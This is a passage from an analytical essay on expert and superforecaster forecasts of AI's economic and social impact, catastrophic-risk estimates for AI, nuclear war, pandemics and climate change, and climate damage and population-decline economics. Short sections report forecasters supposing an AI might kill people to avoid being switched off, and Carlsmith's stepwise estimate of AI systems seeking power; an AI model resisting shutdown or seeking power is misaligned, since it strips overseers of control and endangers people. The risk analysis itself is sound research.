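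In the first round, experts gave an average of 32% to levels 9 and 10 together, and 16% to level 6 or lower. In their written reasons, many with high forecasts argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it adds to intelligence itself and can help to improve AI. They also thought that people were adopting it much faster. Those with low forecasts expected shortages of energy and chips, and many smaller bottlenecks. One noted that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25 years. Sceptics also doubted that AI would deliver much that people want to buy, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

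Optimists and sceptics also disagreed about how much AI had done by mid-2025. Some optimists thought that it had already taken rich countries to level 8 through its effects on geopolitics, energy planning and education. Sceptics often put it at level 5 or 6, "an extension of the Internet". Taken literally, levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand. Well-informed people are unlikely to disagree that much about the facts, so the two groups must have been using the scale differently. This probably also explains some of their disagreement about 2040.

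### What an average level means

An expert who is certain of level 8 has the same mean as one who gives even odds to levels 6 and 10, although they expect very different futures. Averaging levels also gives little weight to the largest outcomes. Suppose that each level really does mean ten times the effect of the one below, and count the effect of a level 8 technology as 1. The experts' answers then give:

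expected effect = (0.35 × 1) + (0.24 × 10) + (0.11 × 100) ≈ 13.8

The lower levels add almost nothing to the expected effect. The total of 13.8 corresponds to about level 9.1, a full level above the experts' mean of 8.06, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Someone could therefore use the same survey to argue that AI will probably be about as important as electricity, based on a typical outcome, or that its effect is 14 times as large, based on expected value, which Silver used for nuclear weapons.

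The figure of 14, however, assumes that each level means ten times the effect of the level below it. If each level meant three times the effect, the expected effect would be only about twice that of a level 8 technology. Because the scale has no unit, the percentages for each level are more useful than any average of them, and even they are best read as answers to a verbal question, such as whether AI will be more like electricity or more like agriculture.

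These forecasts also fit awkwardly with another from the same survey. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the economically useful, non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20%, well below the 35% that experts gave to levels 9 and 10 by 2040. Combining medians and averages like this is crude, but many panellists seem to think that AI could match agriculture or the Industrial Revolution before it can do nearly all non-physical work, or they may not have checked one answer against the other.

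### Vote shares and probabilities

The first report on the panel misdescribed a related question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say at the end of that year that each one best matched actual progress. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, but Murphy and colleagues reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

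The blogger titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 20% for rapid progress if they expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute has since corrected its wording, but nobody knows how many panellists misread the question in the same way, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

The institute asked directly for the probability of each level on the Technological Richter Scale, so that question does not have this problem. But the indirect wording was meant to let the institute count votes in 2030 and reward the panellists who predicted them well. It considers the scale question too subjective ever to score, so it offered ten prizes of $200 for thoughtful explanations instead. The forecasts for 2040 are therefore opinions given without a financial incentive for accuracy.

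The answer options are a smaller worry. Even in the slow scenario, AI can already do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less than that had no suitable option. The lowest option on the scale question is level 5, which is illustrated by a leading brand of windscreen wiper, but hardly anyone would place AI below that level.

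### The panel's record so far

The institute can score many of the panel's other forecasts, and several of those about AI's capabilities already look much too cautious.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six, arrived in November 2026.

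Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this alone does not show that the panel was badly calibrated. Some panellists also thought the prize rules nearly ruled out 2027, whatever happened in mathematics, because the award must come at least two years after a solution is published. That does not explain the low forecasts for 2030. The top quarter of experts had given at least a 50% chance for that date and the bottom quarter 10% or less, so the proof favours the top quarter's view by a Bayes factor of at least five. It is also strong evidence against the argument, common among those with low forecasts, that existing kinds of AI could not produce the necessary conceptual breakthroughs.

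The panel was less accurate on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems from the research group Epoch AI. In mid-2025 the best score on its first three tiers was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, the threshold for "saturation". This is not the probability that the panel gave to saturation.

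By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model with that score would almost certainly pass 90% on the easier tiers too, so the 23% of experts who had forecast saturation were right, four years before the forecast's deadline.

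The third test uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

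The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. METR's earlier results for tasks completed half the time suggest that task length doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued, task length would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight between about October 2026 and February 2027. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

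### What the misses say about social impact

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to one of those outcomes, AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

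But the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, not the $4.50 they expected. They underestimated how well software would do on tests and overestimated progress in equipment that companies had to build and pay for, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. AI's place on the scale in 2040 will depend on progress in both software and equipment.

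Good forecasts of test scores don't guarantee good forecasts of wider effects. Epoch AI's article analyses a survey of 421 volunteers, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But they underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion a year by then when the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

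The panel's misses are a strong reason to bring forward its dates for what AI will be able to do, especially in mathematics and programming, but they justify a smaller increase in its forecasts of social impact. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes few people's lives, and an expert who thought it was decades away could still be right that hospitals and building firms will be slow to change. One argument for a larger increase is that some sceptics based their low forecasts on what they thought AI would be unable to do, and they were partly wrong. Another is that the panel gave its latest answers about 2040 before the FrontierMath result and the Riemann proof.

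The 2022 tournament gives little support for picking out the most accurate panellists and adopting their views about 2040. Forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### How far experts and the public differ

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, invited less systematic comparisons with earlier technologies by asking experts to describe AI's effects by 2040 in their own words. In the centre's *Losses and gains*, Klaus Bruhn Jensen, a professor of communications, predicted changes to daily life similar in scale to those the internet brought between the 1990s and the 2020s. Silver puts the internet at level 8, so his prediction matches the panel's most common answer. According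 to the overall summary in *Experts Imagine the Impact of AI by 2040* (2024), the experts thought that people would have to rethink what it means to be human and reinvent or replace major institutions, which sounds more like level 9.

The panel's public members consistently rank AI lower than its experts do. In the first round, the public thought level 7 was most likely and gave level 9 or above a 22% chance, compared with the experts' 32%. Among people who answered both rounds, the gap between the two groups' means grew slightly, from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

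The public is also less confident that AI will do good, which is a separate matter from how much it will do. The size of that gap varies a great deal between surveys. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares its own results with those of a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, and the panel answered a similar question in spring 2026:

| Survey | Experts or practitioners with a positive view | Public with a positive view |
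|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 56% | 17% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | 33% | 10% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | 57.5% | 42.0% |

Experts were about three times as likely as the public to be positive in the first two surveys, but only 1.4 times as likely on the panel. Differences between the questions may explain part of this. The panel's public members are also unusual because most had already taken part in long research projects for the institute. Weighting them by age, income and party does not make their interest in the subject typical.

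Experts and the public hardly differ on some effects of AI. About two-thirds of each group on the panel expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters. The two groups disagree much more about whether AI will help people make difficult decisions, with 58% of experts but only 37% of the public thinking it will.

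## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Many people who rank AI very high are thinking mainly of the harm it could do, not of its net impact. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, and many other researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which quotes the statement, points out that many of the signatories were independent of the industry. The statement gives no probability and doesn't mention productivity, so someone could sign it and still expect AI to add less to economic growth than steam power did.

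### Expected harm

People who rank dangers usually compare expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster times the harm it would do, much as Silver did when he rated nuclear weapons.

One hypothetical invention raises world income by 10% and hurts nobody. Another raises it by 1% but brings a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. An economist would rank the first far higher by its effect on income, but the second would kill an average of 800,000 people a year (0.001 × 800 million), about two-thirds as many as die on the world's roads. The second would also have a 92% chance of getting through its first 80 years without a disaster, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

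Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Whether that makes it worse than the deaths alone is a value judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how much this judgement can matter in weighing the benefits of faster science against its dangers. The annual risk of death implied by specialists' forecasts was 18 times that implied by superforecasters', but even the higher risk was too small to affect the case for science much. The extinction risks implied by the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 143, and that difference could decide whether faster science is worth having.

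### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a hundred years. He put the chance at one in 10 for unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His estimate for all dangers together was one in six. These were one person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are not "completely objective" and show only the right order of magnitude.

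In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a major donor had stopped funding work on arms control. He saw mixed changes in the risks from pandemics and AI. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but companies had developed vaccines in one year, when the previous record was ten. Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded most of his old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking actions. Developers have since turned them into agents, so that reason is now much weaker.

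The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made individual forecasts, exchanged written arguments in teams and then revised their forecasts. Their short-term predictions about AI proved too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate long-term forecasts, so it rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' forecasts. It asked about the worst pandemics in a separate survey, without discussion, because it feared that written arguments might contain dangerous information.

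A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's estimates for 2120. The median forecasts come from summaries by Rose Hadshar, Bridget Williams and the institute.

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Existential catastrophe, Ord |
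|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | – | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% (engineered only) |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

The two groups differed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction forecasts was largest for pathogens, at more than eightyfold, compared with about eightfold for AI and sevenfold for nuclear weapons. The pathogen ratio relies on forecasts from only seven specialists, and more than half of the 14 who started were graduate students.

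Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe roughly suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. A nuclear war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and leave people alive on remote islands. Some forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places, but others thought it might do so to avoid being switched off, or might use up resources that people need to survive.

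The order therefore depends on how the two columns are combined. Suppose that extinction kills eight billion people and every lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures then give about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If lesser catastrophes killed 20% of humanity instead, nuclear weapons would rank first again, with 69 million expected deaths against 58 million from AI.

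When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion as if nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, they put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as more neglected but didn't think it should get the most money overall.

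### Newer forecasts and their thresholds

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of several dangers would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave war 23%, natural pandemics 22%, AI 10%, climate change 2.5% and biological weapons 2.2%. AI ranks lower here than in Ord's list partly because covid and the world wars have already passed this threshold, whereas nothing has ever come close to causing human extinction. Individual forecasts for AI ranged from 1% to 40%.

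In May and June 2026, the institute's expert panel answered a question much like the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The typical expert attributed two-thirds of that total risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total under slow progress.

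These figures are no evidence that experts have become more worried since 2022, when the tournament's AI specialists gave an unconditional estimate of 12%. The comparison is loose, though, because the tournament recruited partly from organisations that study existential risk. The panel's members also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and if they have underestimated progress in general, their answers imply a risk closer to 10% than to 2%. But the rapid scenario is demanding, since AI would have to match or surpass the best people at physical as well as mental tasks.

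For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The panel's median for AI by 2030 was 1%, even with rapid progress.

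Most of that difference probably comes from how the two sources defined a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues included any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which Hurricane Katrina did), or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The panel's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

| What AI would have to cause | Who answered | By | Median or average probability |
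|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Panel experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Delphi experts, 2025 | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| A million deaths in one year | Samotsvety, 2024 | 2034 | 10% |
| The death of more than 10% of humanity | Panel experts, 2026 | 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |
| Extinction | Tournament specialists, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |

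Estimates of different risks can be compared fairly only if they use the same threshold for catastrophe. In Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 110 experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the 21.5% for AI, which uses a different threshold.

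### What each number rests on

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war start from about 80 years of experience. Some tournament participants counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and found one or two, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate uses. Others counted wars that had killed a tenth of humanity and found none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* quotes one team as saying that such choices can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some participants added near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessed how close each had come to war.

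The death toll of a nuclear war depends heavily on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Scientists have physical models of it, but no actual nuclear winter to test them against. Some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Ord knew of no scientifically established way for a war with the arsenals of 2020 to cause human extinction.

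Natural pandemics have a longer record. Tournament teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Samotsvety, which used a lower death threshold, made a similar adjustment. It counted four pandemics that met its threshold in the past century, which implies a 33.5% chance per decade (1 − 0.96^10), but settled on 22%. Engineered pandemics have almost no record, so estimates for them depend on how easily people could make a dangerous pathogen and why anyone would want to.

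AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, has neither a historical record nor a physical model. Forecasters have to rely on arguments, and some break them into steps. Hadshar summarises an estimate for 2070 by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, each of whose steps assumes the ones before it:

1. Companies are able to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans (65%).
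2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems then seek power and do more than about $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%, and the rest of the argument lowers this to a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The steps make it easier to see where people disagree, but they don't make the result precise. Lowering each of the four probabilities by 15 percentage points would reduce their product to 4%, while raising each by 15 points would increase it to 33%.

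### Why climate change ranks low for extinction

Ord divides the risk from climate change into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that causes and how much damage the warming does. The world is not on the highest emissions path scientists had considered, the one many of the direst predictions assumed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The likely range was 1.5–4.5°C and is now 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely, and extreme warming accounted for most of the existential risk.

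Climate change can still do enormous harm. Global Challenges Foundation's *Catastrophic Climate Change* (2025) classes it as a catastrophic risk because warming strains societies and pushes natural systems towards tipping points. Samotsvety cites a World Health Organization forecast of 250,000 extra deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, ten million people would die over forty years without passing a threshold of a million deaths in any one year. Rankings based on sudden mass death therefore leave out most of this harm, as well as the economic damage.

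### Judgement or measurement?

Critics say that such figures are judgements presented as measurements. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor, 2020) challenged Ord's claims about AI and pandemics, and Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate for extinction from AI as 0.0005%. Ord's 10% covers more than extinction, but it is still 20,000 times as high, a larger gap than measurements of the same thing would show.

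Estimates of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities.

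Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the month after March 2022. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was about four million times the lowest. All eight thought the risk was very small, so they might still have given a Londoner similar advice. Estimating AI risk has the added problem that few people know enough about both the technology and the dangers it might worsen. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised this and discussed using language models in place of human experts, but worried that this was untested.

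The usual defence of these estimates is that people can't avoid making them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Politicians who debate AI risk already assume that it is or isn't large enough to matter, and Karger would rather they stated a number that others could dispute. But he admits that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

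The defence works better for a range than for a single number. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by a tenth, and a government values each life at $1 million. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.0125%. A government that refuses to pay for it must think either that the chance is lower or that the programme would be less effective. It doesn't have to choose between estimates of 2% and 12%, because both are above the threshold, and it could reasonably check whether the programme would cut the chance by a tenth instead. Saeri and colleagues say their results summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

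### Why debate changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views during the four-month tournament, though they were paid to persuade each other. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which they did more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influenced all three estimates.

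The format may have caused some of the stubbornness. In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants complained that the written exchanges were slow and tiring, and one reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in 2023 with a smaller group. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. According to Karger, they each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well. The concerned group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but they expected the answer to the best of these to narrow the gap by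 only about one percentage point.

The two groups agreed more closely on other forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. The timing matters for policy because people who expect the danger in 200 years think there is much more time to prepare.

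### How the dangers affect each other

AI could change the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, so a table that lists the three in separate rows can wrongly suggest that they are independent. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain skill levels, such as matching a team of experts on a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology. Over ten years, that would raise the risk from about 3% to 14%.

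AI does not have to make pandemics more likely overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same experts expected two safeguards, including checks on suspicious customers and orders, to bring the risk back close to its original level. AI may also speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Ord notes that biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted 200 million. He also worries that faster biology could create new dangers before people have time to respond.

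AI's effect on nuclear war could also go either way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes growing opportunities to build AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. A better warning system might have recognised the false alarm of 1983, but an automated one might have acted on it without someone like Stanislav Petrov there to doubt it. Conversely, the concerned group in the 2023 project said that a long war between major powers would considerably change their estimates of AI risk, perhaps because governments at war would rush to build more powerful systems.

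These links make it hard to add up the rows. Samotsvety counts deaths from an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war under all three of AI, biological weapons and war, so adding its percentages would count those deaths three times. The 18 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated at 10% or more also overlap. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18).

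A reader also cannot find AI's share of the total by comparing its row with the others. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, the first group would probably count the deaths under AI, while a health ministry might count them under pandemics.

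## AI beside climate change and population decline, and how priorities are set

Climate change ranks low in estimates of extinction risk, and population decline hardly appears in them. Both could still change incomes as much as a major technology does, so economists can compare them with AI by their effect on income. Economists' estimates of the cost of climate change by 2100 range from about 3% of world output to more than half.

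### Warming and what it will cost

The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. The United Nations Environment Programme expects warming to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) lists several groups' central estimates from 2025, which range from 2.4°C to 2.9°C under current policies. A difference of half a degree matters a great deal, but economists disagree much more about the damage from warming than climate scientists do about how much warming to expect.

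The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that William Nordhaus began in the early 1990s. Its 2023 version uses a simple formula, based on a statistical summary of earlier studies:

share of output lost = 0.0035 × (warming in °C)²

At 3°C that is about 3%. In *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up*, Baptista, Costa and Unsal (2026) instead built their estimate from local damage. Their OECD model covers heat stress, floods, changing harvests and rising seas in 927 regions. It links the regions through trade, migration and supply chains, so a flooded factory in one region can raise costs in another.

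Bilal and Känzig reached a far higher figure in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2026.

| Estimate | Warming or scenario | Loss by 2100 | Equivalent cut in annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 3°C | 3% | 0.04 points |
| Baptista and colleagues | Current policies | 6.3% | 0.09 points |
| Baptista and colleagues | High emissions | 18% | 0.27 points |
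| Bilal and Känzig | 3°C | 53% (range 29–77%) | 1.0 points |

The last column spreads each loss evenly over the 74 years to 2100. All four losses are relative to income in a world with less warming, not to today's income. If income per person would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year, it would triple by 2100. A 6.3% loss would leave people 2.8 times as rich as they are now, and a 53% loss would leave them 1.4 times as rich.

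### Why the damage estimates differ so much

Most earlier studies tested whether a country's economy did worse in years when that country was unusually hot. To avoid confusing the effects of heat with those of events such as a world recession, economists subtract whatever affected all countries in the same year. That also removes any damage that a warmer planet does everywhere at once. For example, droughts and storms depend heavily on ocean temperatures, so a country can suffer from a warm Pacific in a year when its own temperatures are mild.

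Bilal and Känzig studied how world output changed after the whole planet was unusually warm, as it is during an El Niño. They found that a temporary rise in global temperature, scaled to 1°C, lowered output per person by 14% after six years. Because the warming partly fades in that time, they calculated that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower it by more than 20%. When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, they got about 3%, similar to other researchers' estimates. Using global instead of national temperature therefore explains nearly all of the difference between their main estimate and the others.

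Their result held up under many checks, including leaving out El Niños and volcanic eruptions. But it extrapolates from small warm spells lasting a few years to a large, permanent change, which people have more time to adapt to. It also implies that the world would be more than 20% richer today if it had not warmed since 1960. Bilal and Känzig argue that economists could have missed such a loss because it built up slowly, but a loss that large would be hard to overlook. EDHEC Climate Institute values the paper as a test of whether local studies overlook shared shocks, and notes that a single global figure cannot show which places lose most.

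Estimates also depend on whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) uses this distinction to sort the literature. If warming lowers the level of output by 0.2%, output will still be 0.2% lower in 2100. If it instead lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points every year for 75 years, output will be 14% lower. Because the two effects look the same in the first year, they are hard to tell apart with only a few decades of data. Bilal and Känzig assumed level effects, so growth effects do not explain their high figure.

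A third high estimate is no longer usable. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) estimated in Nature that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. They retracted the paper in December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). One group of critics had found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Removing that country reduced a projected loss of 62% by 2100 to about a third of that, close to earlier estimates. Christof Schötz, a researcher at PIK and the Technical University of Munich, showed that the paper had also understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as separate evidence, even though they share the same booms and slumps.

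The three researchers posted a revised analysis that puts the loss of income by mid-century at 17%, down from 19% in the original. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not resolve his objections. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) states that the damage still outweighs the cost of cutting emissions, but notes that the new version had not been peer reviewed. By then, the mistake had spread to the climate scenarios of a network of central banks, which had just used the original paper to update them, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

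The OECD figure is probably too low, since it covers only four hazards and leaves out deaths, wildfires and war. Bilal and Känzig's figure is probably too high if people adapt over decades in ways they cannot during a two-year warm spell. The range between the two is wide, but even its lower half exceeds what steam added to British growth before 1830.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In a 2026 paper described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak, of about nine billion around 2056. They estimate that women now have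 at most 2.19 children on average, below the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable.

That difference is well within the margin of error, as they admit. Their better evidence is that the UN has kept lowering its forecast for the world's population in 2100, from 11.2 billion in the 2015 edition to 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition. Colombia's fertility rate is already 1.01 and Thailand's is 0.87, so very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries.

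Jones (2022) asked in *The End of Economic Growth?* how population decline affects living standards. In the equation he proposed in 1995, technological progress slows towards zero once the number of researchers stops growing. If that number shrinks, technology never advances beyond a certain level, and Jones describes the result as stagnating living standards "for a population that vanishes".

The ceiling exists because the amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year for ever, all their future work adds up to only 200 years of research at today's rate (1 ÷ 0.005). Using Jones's 1995 equation with λ = 1, the ceiling is:

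final technology ÷ today's technology = (1 + β × g ÷ η)^(1 ÷ β)

Here g is today's growth rate of technology, η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 3 and g = 1%, a decline of 0.5% a year would limit technology to the cube root of 7, or about 1.9, times its current level. In the UN's low projection, the population shrinks at about that pace, from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100.

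AI could change this result in two ways, depending on whether it helps researchers or replaces them:

| Research effort | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of people | 1.6 | None, but growth slows towards zero |
| People decline by 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Same decline, but AI makes each researcher ten times as productive | 2.9 | 3.9 |
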